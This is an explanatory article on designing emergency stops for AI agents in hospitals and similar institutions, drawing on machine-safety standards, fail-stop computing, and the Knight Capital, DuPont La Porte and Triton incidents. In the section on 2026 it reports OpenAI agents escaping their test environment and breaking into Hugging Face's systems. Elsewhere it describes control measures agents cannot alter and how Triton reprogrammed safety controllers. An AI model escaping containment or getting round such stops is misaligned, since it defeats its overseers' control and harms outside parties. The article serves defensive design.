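# Emergency shutdown of AI systems in networked institutions

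## What is an emergency shutdown for an AI system?

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is a deliberate, immediate end to its ability to act. An institution may need one when it has given an AI system its own accounts, through which the system can write to databases, send messages or place orders without anyone checking each step. Shutting the system down means cutting it off from those accounts, its tools and the network.

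An emergency stop is a built-in mechanism, ready for immediate use, that ends an AI system's ability to act. It is meant for active harm, which is damage the system causes by continuing to act, such as wrong orders, deleted records, or messages that send staff to the wrong ward. It is easy to confuse with a fallback plan, a written procedure for doing the institution's work without the system. Institutions use the fallback plan during an outage, when the system's absence causes damage because, for example, nobody is placing orders.

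An institution needs a way to take over an AI system's tasks as well as a way to stop it, because a successful stop immediately causes an outage. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities drawn up with comments from more than 100 conference participants, says shutdown is hard partly because critical tasks then have to pass to another system. For example, if a car's software shuts down at speed, something still has to bring the car to the kerb.

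### The emergency stop on machines

The idea comes from factories, where the emergency stop is usually a red button within reach of the machine's operator. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, defines the emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people, the machine or work in progress. It must always be available and must override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of trapped people. It stays in force until a person resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not start the machine.

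These rules make sense for someone who is frightened, in a hurry and possibly ignorant of how the machine works. One clause goes furthest, requiring designers to build the function so that nobody has to think about the effects before pressing the button. The designers therefore have to consider those effects in advance. ISO requires the stop to end hazardous movement without creating additional hazards or needing further action from anyone. That can mean braking at a particular rate, following a fixed shutdown sequence or keeping some equipment switched on. For example, a magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece by magnetism, has to stay on during the stop because releasing a spinning piece of steel would cause an accident. It is much less clear whether anyone can work out the effects of stopping an AI agent in advance, so that a night supervisor can press the button without having to consider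 them first.

Under the standard, an emergency stop supplements guards and other safeguards but never replaces them. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Each stop device has a span of control, the section of machinery that it halts. This is normally the whole machine, but designers may choose a smaller span where, for instance, stopping all the linked machinery could create new hazards.

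*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none of them pressed the marked stop button, which was in plain view. He died ten days later. This was a missed stop, where a system is not stopped when it needs to be. The opposite failure is a false stop, where a system is stopped when nothing is wrong. On a crowded escalator, a false stop can also injure people.

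How a machine comes to rest is the business of a companion standard on electrical equipment, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers know it as IEC 60204-1, and it sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately. Nothing then governs how the machine slows down, so engineers call it an uncontrolled stop.
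- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to an orderly halt, and removes it afterwards.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. On a robot arm, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the arm keeps to its planned path as it slows and its drives stay live after it has stopped.

*Stop Category*, from the glossary of the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdown in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. This is probably because a single stray command could move a machine that is stopped but still powered. That leaves categories 0 and 1, and designers choose between them by assessing the particular machine's risks.

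The same glossary defines a category 1 stop as one that cuts the power once the machine has reached a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system, and whatever depended on it, can remain without causing further harm. A lathe is in a safe state once it stops moving. But halting a chemical plant abruptly can, as Perez notes, cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so trained people have to shut it down in a set order.

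### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions over several steps with little supervision. Song and colleagues add that an agent adapts to uncertain outcomes and may create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents.

In an invented example, a hospital group runs an agent that books beds, drafts medication orders and messages staff. The agent uses an outside supplier's model and connects to the group's records, pharmacy and messaging systems. A surgical patient is ready to leave the recovery room and needs a bed.

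A program on one of the hospital's servers gathers the relevant facts and sends them as text to the supplier's inference service, the computers that run the model and answer requests. The model is a very large set of numbers that turns incoming text into outgoing text. Its output includes a request for the list of free beds, in a format the program recognises. The program then runs the matching tool, a small piece of software that can do one kind of thing, such as query the bed list or file a draft order. To get into the records system, the tool presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets software use an account or service. The program sends the bed list to the model as more text, and the model's next output contains a request to book bed 14. This process repeats until the output contains no more requests.

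The model alone therefore changes nothing on the ward. Each booking, order and message has to go through the program, a tool and a credential, and most of these belong to the hospital. In the usual vocabulary the supplier is the developer, the company that makes the model, and the hospital group is the deployer, the institution that puts it to work. (A third company may own the computers in between.)

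### Halting the program

The program at the centre of this loop is ordinary software, and ordinary software controls can end it. Linux, an operating system widely used on servers, does this with signals, which are short notices delivered to a running program. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)* page, programmers can have a program accept the default result of most signals, ignore them, or run its own routine in response. These include SIGTERM, the usual termination signal. But no program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, which ends a program, or SIGSTOP, which freezes it.

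The model's output does not affect this method. The model might output a long argument for carrying on, or a perfectly formatted request to book another bed, but the program that would have received the text is no longer running, and the operating system does not use the text. The method requires a person or a monitoring program with the authority to send the signal, and an agent without the authority to undo it.

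The signals match the machine categories fairly well. SIGKILL resembles category 0 because the program gets no chance to finish and may leave a medication order half written. An operator can achieve something like category 1 by sending SIGTERM, allowing the program ten seconds to complete or withdraw the order, and then sending SIGKILL whether or not it has finished. SIGSTOP by itself is closer to category 2, because the frozen program stays in memory with its credentials and can be resumed with one more signal. This may suit an investigator who wants to examine the program's memory, but it is a poor way to end active harm.

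The guarantee covers only the computer on which the signal is sent, though. An operator can send the signal to one program, a group of programs, or everything on that computer.

### Why there is no single plug

Suppose the hospital's agent starts drafting wrong doses one night, and the night supervisor has someone kill the program on the server. Orders the agent has already filed are still waiting in the pharmacy system, and its messages are still on people's phones. The IT department's backup copy of the program keeps running on another server. The agent's credentials also keep working until they expire or someone revokes them, and until then any other software that holds them can use them.

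The supervisor could instead call the supplier and ask it to refuse the hospital's requests. That would stop new output from the model, but the program could still carry out the steps it had already received. Shutting off the pharmacy system would stop the orders, but it would also lock out the pharmacists, and the agent would keep booking beds.

Each of these measures has what machine engineers call a span of control, and none covers the whole agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) makes the same point about powerful AI systems in general: they run across multiple computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Perez makes a similar argument from a legal perspective: several parties control an agent, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Permissions that expire automatically are a partial remedy. A security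 specialist in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends time-limited credentials so that agents do not operate indefinitely. The strict version is a lease, a permission to act that lapses unless someone or something renews it at short intervals.

A safe state is harder to define for an AI agent than for a lathe because stopping the program is only part of it. In the hypothetical hospital, a clinician would also have to confirm or cancel every order the agent left in the queue, each bed would have to be assigned to only one patient, and staff would have to know which messages to disregard. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but, as Perez observes, the requirement does not specify what counts as one.

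### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, one of which, Claude Fable 5, had been public for three days. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. Anyone who had already built it into their daily work faced an outage that began with a decision they had no part in.

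A case of active harm occurred in July, when OpenAI agents being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IT Brew reported that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. By September OpenAI had overhauled its response system, and Axios reported that the goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

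Some evidence also suggests that stops are rare. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reports of harm from the public AI Incident Database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, no person or mechanism stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority for one, while cases involving agents and physical systems mostly lacked the technical capacity. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because a database of harms will tend to leave out systems that someone stopped in time. The finding about agents is more worrying for a hospital, since legal authority to halt an agent is of little use without a mechanism for doing so.

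## Why does a plan for outages fail when the system is doing harm?

A fallback plan is written for a system that has stopped working, but a system that is doing harm is still running. If the hospital's clinicians start writing medication orders by hand while the agent keeps filing wrong ones, the pharmacy receives both. Engineers who build dependable computers have long treated stopping and producing wrong output as different problems, and their reasons apply fairly directly to AI agents.

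### Silent failure and active failure

A broken component is easiest to deal with when it simply stops. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described an ideal version, a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure and does so before the effects become visible. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), gave the fail-stop processor three defining properties:

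- It halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives the failure intact, and the other processors can read it.

Suppose a job needs ten processors that halt when they fail, and the designers want it to continue after two failures. They install twelve. When one halts, the others detect this, read its stored work and divide what remains. They don't have to allow for the possibility that its last results were wrong, or that it is still sending instructions.

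Schneider observed that most protocols for fault-tolerant systems assumed processors like this, although most real processors do not come close. To withstand one failure, his proposed approximation runs the same program on two processors and keeps copies of its stored data on three more. If the two request different changes to the data, the storage processors signal both to halt. They also reject any later changes from that pair, because a faulty processor might not halt.

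Running the same program on two processors and comparing the results catches broken hardware, because the processors are unlikely to break in the same way at the same moment. It is much less effective against mistakes in the program, since both copies would make the same mistake and agree. Similarly, two copies of an AI model that receive the same mixed-up patient record may well produce the same wrong dose.

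*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies the ways systems fail. In a halt failure, the system's activity stops, and silence is the special case in which it delivers nothing. In an erratic failure, the system keeps delivering output, but both the content and the timing are wrong, such as when it babbles. In a content failure, the system delivers the wrong content on time, as the hospital's agent would if it filed wrong doses at its usual pace. The paper uses "outage" for all of these, which is broader than the everyday sense of a service that is missing.

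They also distinguish failures that set off a warning from failures that do not. Wrong output is often harder to catch than no output. If the agent stops responding, somebody soon notices that the bed bookings are missing, but a wrong dose arrives in the same queue and format as a right one.

### What a continuity plan assumes

Contingency planners mostly plan for components that have stopped. *Contingency Planning Guide for Information Technology Systems*, which Swanson, Wohl and colleagues wrote for US government agencies, defines contingency planning as interim measures to recover services after an emergency or disruption, such as moving to another site, using other equipment or doing the work by hand. These measures all replace something that is missing, without removing anything.

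Under the guide's 2010 edition, by Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, staff first activate the plan and notify one another, for instance through a call tree, in which each person phones the next few. They then assess the outage, recover the service, and return to normal operation.

It is not clear how the night supervisor would start this sequence while the agent is drafting wrong doses, because nothing is down. The bed list is updating, orders are arriving and messages are going out. *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article with contributions from the software vendor Rubrik, points out that an AI system can be available, responsive and "quietly wrong", and that a dashboard built to show whether the system is up will not reveal this. Staff who notice a problem may misread it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post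 on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the first signs of an AI emergency would often look like a generic outage or security failure.

If the supervisor activates the plan anyway, clinicians begin writing orders on paper while the system is still running. The pharmacy then has two sets of orders for the same patients, perhaps with two doses of the same drug. Taking over from a component is safe only once it has stopped. Schneider warned of the equivalent problem in computing, where the consequences can be disastrous if processors disagree about whether another processor has halted and it has not.

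Institutions do have plans for harm in progress. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues list a cyber incident response plan separately from the contingency plan. But a malfunctioning agent may fit neither plan, because it is still running and, unlike an intruder, it logs in with credentials that the hospital gave it.

Guidance written for agents can also blur the difference between an outage and a system doing harm. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* describes the desired outcome as trained staff carrying out well-rehearsed manual procedures when agents "fail completely or behave unexpectedly". That is good advice for an agent that has failed completely, but if an agent is behaving unexpectedly, someone needs to stop it first.

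A planner could add "switch the agent off" as the first line of the fallback plan. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the agent does while people find the plan, agree that it applies and carry out the instruction.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented example of that delay involves an ordinary trading program with no AI agent. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders (parent orders) and sent smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues until each parent order was filled.

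The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

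The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 its programmers reused Power Peg's old flag to switch on the new code. This worked on seven servers, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which rapidly sent out child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded.

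Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff, mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

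At the market opening, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in an internal account that had a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop trading. If the positions had built up at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. The monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

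The technology team then tried to find the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a sensible response to a bad update, since going back to the previous version is a standard way to restore a service. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and orders carrying the reused flag were still arriving, so the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

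The same action can therefore be right for an outage and wrong for active harm. If SMARS had simply stopped working after the update, the rollback would probably have brought it back, and a mistaken diagnosis would only have delayed the recovery. Because SMARS was still trading, Knight was testing each attempted fix on the live market.

According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when the program itself behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight did know how to build automatic stops, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

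A rehearsal for an outage caused active harm at Knight in October 2011. The firm ran a disaster recovery test with artificial data over a weekend. On the Monday morning a trading desk was still using the test data by mistake to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed that one system so that it would stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could send out erroneous orders.

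Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which covers brokers' risk controls. This is one case, and a regulator's order naturally focuses on missing controls. Still, the sequence of events is hard to dismiss. People noticed the problem, had no agreed point at which to disconnect the system, and spent the time trying to diagnose the problem instead.

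Operators need to know the cause of a problem to repair it, but they can often stop the harm before they know the cause. According to Perez, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### The time budget

A simple formula gives a first estimate of what such a delay costs:

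harm = rate of harmful actions × (time to detect + time to decide + time to execute)

Suppose an agent performs 20 harmful actions a second and staff need 60 seconds to detect the problem. In one institution, the person who notices has to phone a supervisor, who phones a manager, who phones an engineer, who logs in and shuts the agent down by hand. Deciding and executing take 22 minutes, so the agent is active for 1,380 seconds and performs 27,600 harmful actions. In another, the person who notices can use a built-in stop. Deciding and executing take five seconds, so the agent is active for 65 seconds and performs 1,300 harmful actions.

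Of those 1,300 actions, 1,200 happen before anyone knows something is wrong, so an institution that has a five-second stop gains little by making it faster. A one-second stop would still allow 1,220 actions, while halving the detection time to 30 seconds would cut the total to 700. With the phone chain, the same improvement in detection would only reduce the total from 27,600 to 27,000. It therefore makes sense to get rid of the phone chain first and then work on detection.

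The formula can also show that a built-in stop is not worth building. If an agent files six wrong orders an hour, about two will go through before the phone chain stops it, and probably none with the built-in stop. Preventing two wrong meeting-room bookings is not worth much engineering, but preventing two wrong medication orders may well be.

By this formula, most of Knight's loss came from the time taken to decide. SMARS averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second, and the eventual loss works out at about $10 million for each minute of trading. Detection was quick, at least in that senior staff saw the positions at the opening. The SEC does not give a time for disconnecting the router, but that is unlikely to have taken anything close to 45 minutes. If Knight had disconnected SMARS five minutes after the opening, the loss at the same average rate would have been around $50 million. It might have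 been lower, because the rollback might not have happened by then, though the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the shares.

The formula assumes a steady rate, but a failed repair can raise the rate, as the rollback did. It gives every action the same weight, although one lethal dose matters more than a thousand duplicate messages. It also leaves out harm that continues after the agent has stopped, such as wrong orders still waiting in the pharmacy's queue. Both examples assume that the stop works when somebody uses it, which has to be checked separately for a phone chain and for a button. The estimate is probably best for comparing two arrangements for the same agent, and much less reliable as a forecast of damage.

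### When the system is only partly wrong

So far this section has treated the system as either silent or harmful, but real failures can be mixed. At first, seven of Knight's servers handled orders correctly while the eighth did not. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an inconsistent failure, because some users receive correct service while others do not. A customer whose order went through one of the seven could have truthfully reported that SMARS was working.

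Disconnecting only the eighth server would have ended the harm with very little disruption, but nobody knew that it was the source. The broker could have stopped the harm without knowing this by disconnecting all of SMARS, a router that handled roughly 1% of all trading in listed US shares. That would have been a serious outage, but it was a better choice than continuing to lose $10 million a minute.

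The choice is harder in the hospital. Suppose the agent's medication orders are wrong, its bed bookings look right, and a full emergency department depends on the bookings. The supervisor could cut off the agent's access to the pharmacy system and let it keep booking beds. This is a good solution if the fault is in something only the dosing uses, such as an outdated drug table. But if the fault is in something both tasks use, such as mixed-up patient records, some of the bed bookings are probably wrong too, and nobody has noticed yet.

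At two in the morning, the supervisor is unlikely to know whether the fault is confined to one task. A reasonable default would be to cut off the harmful task immediately, have someone check a few recent bed bookings against the wards, and stop the whole agent if any are wrong. During the check, staff would run the fallback plan for medication while the agent still handles beds. The difference between silent and active failure still holds, but it applies to each task separately.

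An agent can also do harm by staying silent. If an agent that alerts doctors to dangerous laboratory results fails to send those alerts but otherwise keeps working, patients suffer. Stopping the agent wouldn't help, because there is no wrong action to prevent, and the hospital would lose the agent's other work too. The hospital needs its fallback plan here, with people reading the results themselves. It also needs a way to detect the failure, because no one notices a missing alert that they weren't expecting. Regularly sending the agent a simulated result that should trigger an alert would be enough.

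### Harm too slow to set off an alarm

In other cases every individual action looks acceptable. Suppose an agent ranks patients for a follow-up clinic and places people with one condition slightly too low. A doctor reviewing any single ranking would probably let it pass. The pattern shows up only over hundreds of patients, and Leach warns that an agent can act on a flawed assumption hundreds of times before anyone notices.

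Here, unlike in an outage, detection takes far longer than shutdown. If the agent makes two harmful rankings an hour, day and night, and staff need three weeks to spot the pattern, it makes 1,008 of them before detection. The 22-minute phone chain then adds less than one more. A built-in stop therefore has almost no advantage over a phone call in this case, and the money would be better spent paying someone to compare a sample of the rankings with a doctor's own.

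Slow harm also damages the fallback plan. Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* covers business impact analysis, the study of which activities an institution most needs to keep running. It notes that people design manual procedures assuming the previous system's output was accurate. If an AI system has been producing poor output for days, the staff who take over inherit the errors and may spread them further. The system then lacks the third property of Schneider's fail-stop processor, because the stored work has not survived the failure intact.

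The harm can continue even after a successful shutdown. If the clinic's staff carry on from the agent's last list, they will keep seeing patients in the wrong order. To avoid that, they need to know roughly when the errors began and have a list from before that date.

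## How does a hard-wired stop differ from a written procedure?

A written procedure, such as a 22-minute phone chain, takes effect only when people carry it out, while a hard-wired stop uses equipment to disconnect the system once a person or a sensor triggers it. A five-second stop is better than the phone chain only if it works when needed. The chemical industry has used both for decades, and it has a method for estimating how often the equipment will fail and accident reports that show how people perform.

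### What "hard-wired" can mean

People who call a stop "hard-wired" or "hard-coded" may have any of three properties in mind:

- **Fixed in advance.** Designers have already decided what the stop will do.
- **Independent.** The stop still works when the system it controls is faulty.
- **Usable at once.** Someone can trigger it without first finding a password, a colleague or an engineer.

A stop can be fixed in advance, usable at once, or independent of the agent's program without being all three. The hospital's programmers could write a shutdown routine into the agent's program. The routine would be fixed in advance and usable at once, but it would freeze if the program froze. The supplier's night desk is independent of the program, but the supervisor may have to wait on hold. An engineer standing next to the server could pull out its network cable, which is independent and immediate, but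 nobody would have worked out beforehand what happens to the half-written orders.

An instruction telling the model to stop when asked is also fixed in advance, but it depends entirely on the system it is meant to control. Perez concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, so the stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

An emergency stop needs all three properties. It does not have to be automatic, since a red button has all three even though someone has to press it.

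| | Hard-wired stop | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What must work | The trigger, the logic and the device that cuts the agent off | People must notice the problem, recognise it, find the instructions and have the access to carry them out |
| Speed | Usually seconds after the trigger | Minutes or hours |
| Judgement | Designers exercise it beforehand | Staff exercise it during the emergency |
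| Dependence on the failing system | None if it is truly separate, but shared networks, power or accounts can create hidden links | Low for the paper itself, though staff may rely on the system's own screens to see what is happening |
| Testing | Staff can repeat a test many times, but a full test interrupts the work | Drills take time, and people know they are drills |
| Typical failure | A hidden fault, a bypass that nobody removed, or a situation nobody designed for | A misread alarm, an absent person or a long delay |

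### The automatic shutdown of a chemical plant

The process industry's version of a hard-wired stop is the safety instrumented system. Perez describes it as sensors, logic and shutdown valves that bring a plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. It is one of several layers of protection, after operators responding to alarms and before relief valves and physical containment.

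*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank. An ordinary control system regulates how fast the tank fills. If it opens its valve by mistake, the tank may overflow, so engineers add a safety instrumented system with its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve. This separation matters because if both systems relied on the same sensor and it stuck at "half full", the control system would keep filling the tank and the safety system would not intervene.

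The hospital could build something similar. A monitor on a separate computer would count the agent's medication orders as they arrive in the pharmacy system and block the agent's account if the count exceeded a limit. The monitor should not get its count from the agent's activity report, because a fault in the agent may also make the report wrong.

Many plants are also designed to stop when power or signal is lost. For example, a valve might need power to stay open and have a spring that closes it when the power fails. A cut cable then shuts the plant down, whereas in the opposite design it would leave operators with a stop button that looked normal but did nothing. Perez notes that this is common practice but that the industry's standard does not require it. An AI agent can be set up the same way, with a lease that expires and stops the agent unless the monitor renews it.

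This design causes more false stops, because every network fault between the monitor and the agent would halt bed bookings as well as medication orders. It also makes sense only where "off" is the safe condition. The magnetic chuck on a lathe, for example, has to keep its power because it would otherwise release the workpiece.

### How often will the stop fail?

A fault in a stop can stay hidden for years, because nobody uses the stop while everything is going well. A shutdown valve that has jammed open looks exactly like one that works. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and they look for such failures by testing the stop at regular intervals. For a single component, they estimate the chance that it won't work when needed with this formula:

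average probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval / 2

The failure rate times the interval is approximately the chance that a fault appears between two tests. The fault could appear at any time in the interval, so on average it has been there for half the interval when the next test finds it, which is why the product is divided by two.

Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that has two such failures per million hours and is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The chance of a fault in a given year is about 0.0175, so the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.009, or one in 114. With a test every five years, that average would rise to about 0.044, or one in 23.

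A hard-wired stop fails if any of its components fails. When the components are reliable and fail independently, engineers estimate the stop's probability of failure by adding those of its components. For example, if a sensor, a logic unit and a valve each have a 0.009 probability of failure, the stop's probability of failure is about 0.027.

Tests also miss some faults. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, a white paper from an equipment maker, calls a completely effective test unrealistic. If the yearly test catches nine faults in ten and the rest stay hidden for the component's ten-year life, the component's average probability of failure on demand roughly doubles, from 0.009 to 0.017. A more thorough test would help, but Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* notes that a full test often requires interrupting the process, which costs money.

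Engineers can install a second valve so that either one can stop the flow. If the two valves failed independently, the probability of failure would fall from 0.009 to about 0.0001. But some faults disable both, such as a bad batch of parts or one technician making the same mistake twice. If a tenth of failures are shared in this way, the probability is about 0.001, nearly ten times higher, and shared faults account for almost all of it. The standard formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) therefore include a separate term for common causes.

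Repairs can matter even more. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a duplicated component that fails half as often as the one above, in a plant that keeps running unprotected during a month-long repair. The repair time contributes more than fifty times as much to the average as the hidden faults. Shutting the plant down during repairs removes this contribution. For a hospital, the equivalent rule would be to suspend the agent whenever its emergency stop is out of service.

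### Adding a person

There is no formula for human failure comparable to the one for equipment failure. For illustration, assume that a trained supervisor responds correctly to nine alarms in ten and that equipment tested once a year fails with probability 0.009. If the supervisor has to press a button to trigger the stop, the probability that the supervisor or the equipment fails is about 0.108. Testing the equipment every month would lower this only to 0.101, because nearly all of the risk comes from the supervisor.

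If the stop is automatic and the supervisor is a backup who can disconnect the agent by another route, shutdown fails only if both do, which has a probability of about 0.0009. This assumes that the two fail independently, which isn't true if the supervisor's alarm and the automatic trigger use the same sensor.

The assumption of nine in ten may be too high. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study of unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway in a condition that requires the pilot to abandon the landing and go around. Pilots did so in only about 3% of cases, even though they are highly trained, the rule is clear and the aircraft can perform the manoeuvre. A likely explanation is that most unstable approaches still end in a normal landing, so pilots learn from experience that they can ignore the rule.

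### DuPont La Porte, 2014

Something similar happened with alarms at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. On 15 November 2014, about 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, escaped and killed four workers. *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), the final report by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes what happened.

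The trouble started when a hard-wired interlock failed to close a water valve automatically. Staff had bypassed the interlock for maintenance in the spring and never removed the bypass. Water diluted a raw material, and the unit had to shut down. During the shutdown, water also got into the methyl mercaptan pipe, where it formed an ice-like plug in the cold weather.

Workers spent days trying to clear the pipe, and small leaks set off 32 gas alarms in the 17 hours before the accident. Some staff blamed the alarms on the work in progress. They were also used to the smell of the gas, which people can detect at concentrations far too low to harm them.

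Early on 15 November the plug melted, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into a pipe meant for waste gas. High-pressure alarms started at 2:51. Staff thought the cause was condensed water in the waste gas pipe, a routine problem they had fixed many times by opening drain valves by hand. A worker, probably the shift supervisor, opened the valves, and the escaping chemical killed him.

Between 3:24 and 3:26 three gas detectors in the building triggered alarms on the control panel. The control room operator acknowledged them, but he was concentrating on the pressure and later did not remember them. For a leak like this, the plant's emergency manual required staff to notify a shift supervisor, sound a plant-wide alarm and wear breathing apparatus while dealing with it. But the detectors set off no lights or sirens in the building, so the warning depended on someone in the control room passing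 it on. When a colleague radioed for help at about 3:30, three operators ran in without breathing apparatus and one of them died. His brother died trying to rescue him, and the colleague who had called for help died too.

It took the control room about 40 minutes to grasp how serious the emergency was. Under the manual, the shift supervisor was supposed to brief the emergency team about the chemicals, but he was dead, and neither of his named backups was on site at night. Staff turned off the pump feeding the leak after about three hours and closed the storage tank's emergency isolation valve after seven. CSB thinks that checking the process data earlier might have revealed that the tank was emptying, but the emergency team had the control room operator drawing maps of the building instead.

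The isolation valve could cut off the tank, but somebody first had to work out that the tank was feeding the leak. If engineers had connected the gas detectors directly to the valve, it would have closed at about 3:25, more than six and a half hours earlier than it did. This would not have saved the shift supervisor, and the liquid already in the pipes could still have escaped. The detectors might also have closed the valve repeatedly during the previous day's work, and staff at this plant could plausibly have bypassed it for that reason.

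### Triton, 2017

A stop that is independent of ordinary faults can still be attacked. According to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), attackers used malware called Triton against a safety instrumented system in August 2017. Perez places the attack at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware targeted Triconex safety controllers, the computers that determine when to shut the process down.

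CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis, describes malware in two parts. The first ran on an ordinary PC, communicated with the safety controller, and loaded the second into the controller's memory. The attackers could then change that memory and run their own code by sending specially made network messages. Dragos, the security company that found the malware in November 2017, reports in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that it could be used to replace the shutdown logic.

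Dragos reported that Triton used no inherent vulnerability in the Triconex controllers, whereas Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems?* says that it exploited vulnerabilities in them. Either way, the attackers could reprogram the controllers over a network.

Investigators discovered Triton only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If the attackers had replaced the shutdown logic without triggering a stop, the plant would have kept running normally, and the operators might not have learned that they had no automatic stop until they needed one.

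Triconex controllers need protection from malware, unlike a written procedure on a wall card. Each controller has a physical key switch, and one of its positions allows programming. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to display an alarm whenever the switch is in that position, and to remove the key and keep it secure. It also advised them never to connect laptops from other networks without cleaning them first. For an AI agent, the equivalent of removing the key is to make sure that none of its credentials can change the monitor, the limits or the stop.

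### Why the formula does not work for software

Triton also shows a limit of the failure formula, which describes random faults, whereas an attacker chooses when the stop will fail. Software breaks most of the formula's assumptions even without an attacker.

The formula assumes that faults appear at a constant rate, as they roughly do when valves jam or circuits burn out. A programming mistake, by contrast, is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. If the hospital's stop fails whenever the agent has more than 1,000 connections open, a yearly test with ten connections will always pass, even though the stop will fail on a busy night. At Knight Capital, the obsolete Power Peg code sat unused for nine years before a reused flag activated it.

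The formula also assumes that the stop is as good as new after each test. With software, a successful test applies only to the version and settings that staff tested. A later update to the pharmacy system could break the stop, so the hospital should repeat the test after every relevant change as well as at fixed intervals.

Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, as with Schneider's paired processors. The share of faults they have in common is therefore close to 100%, compared with 10% in the example of the two valves.

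Finally, the formula is meant for stops that people need less than once a year. A paper from the Norwegian university NTNU and research institute SINTEF shows that when a stop is needed more often, its probability of failure must be lower to keep the accident rate within the same limit. Nobody yet knows how often a hospital will need to stop an agent.

The industry's standard also includes criteria beyond the formula. ABB, an equipment supplier, lists three: the probability of failure, the arrangement of the hardware, and "systematic capability", which includes the method engineers used to design and build the safety function.

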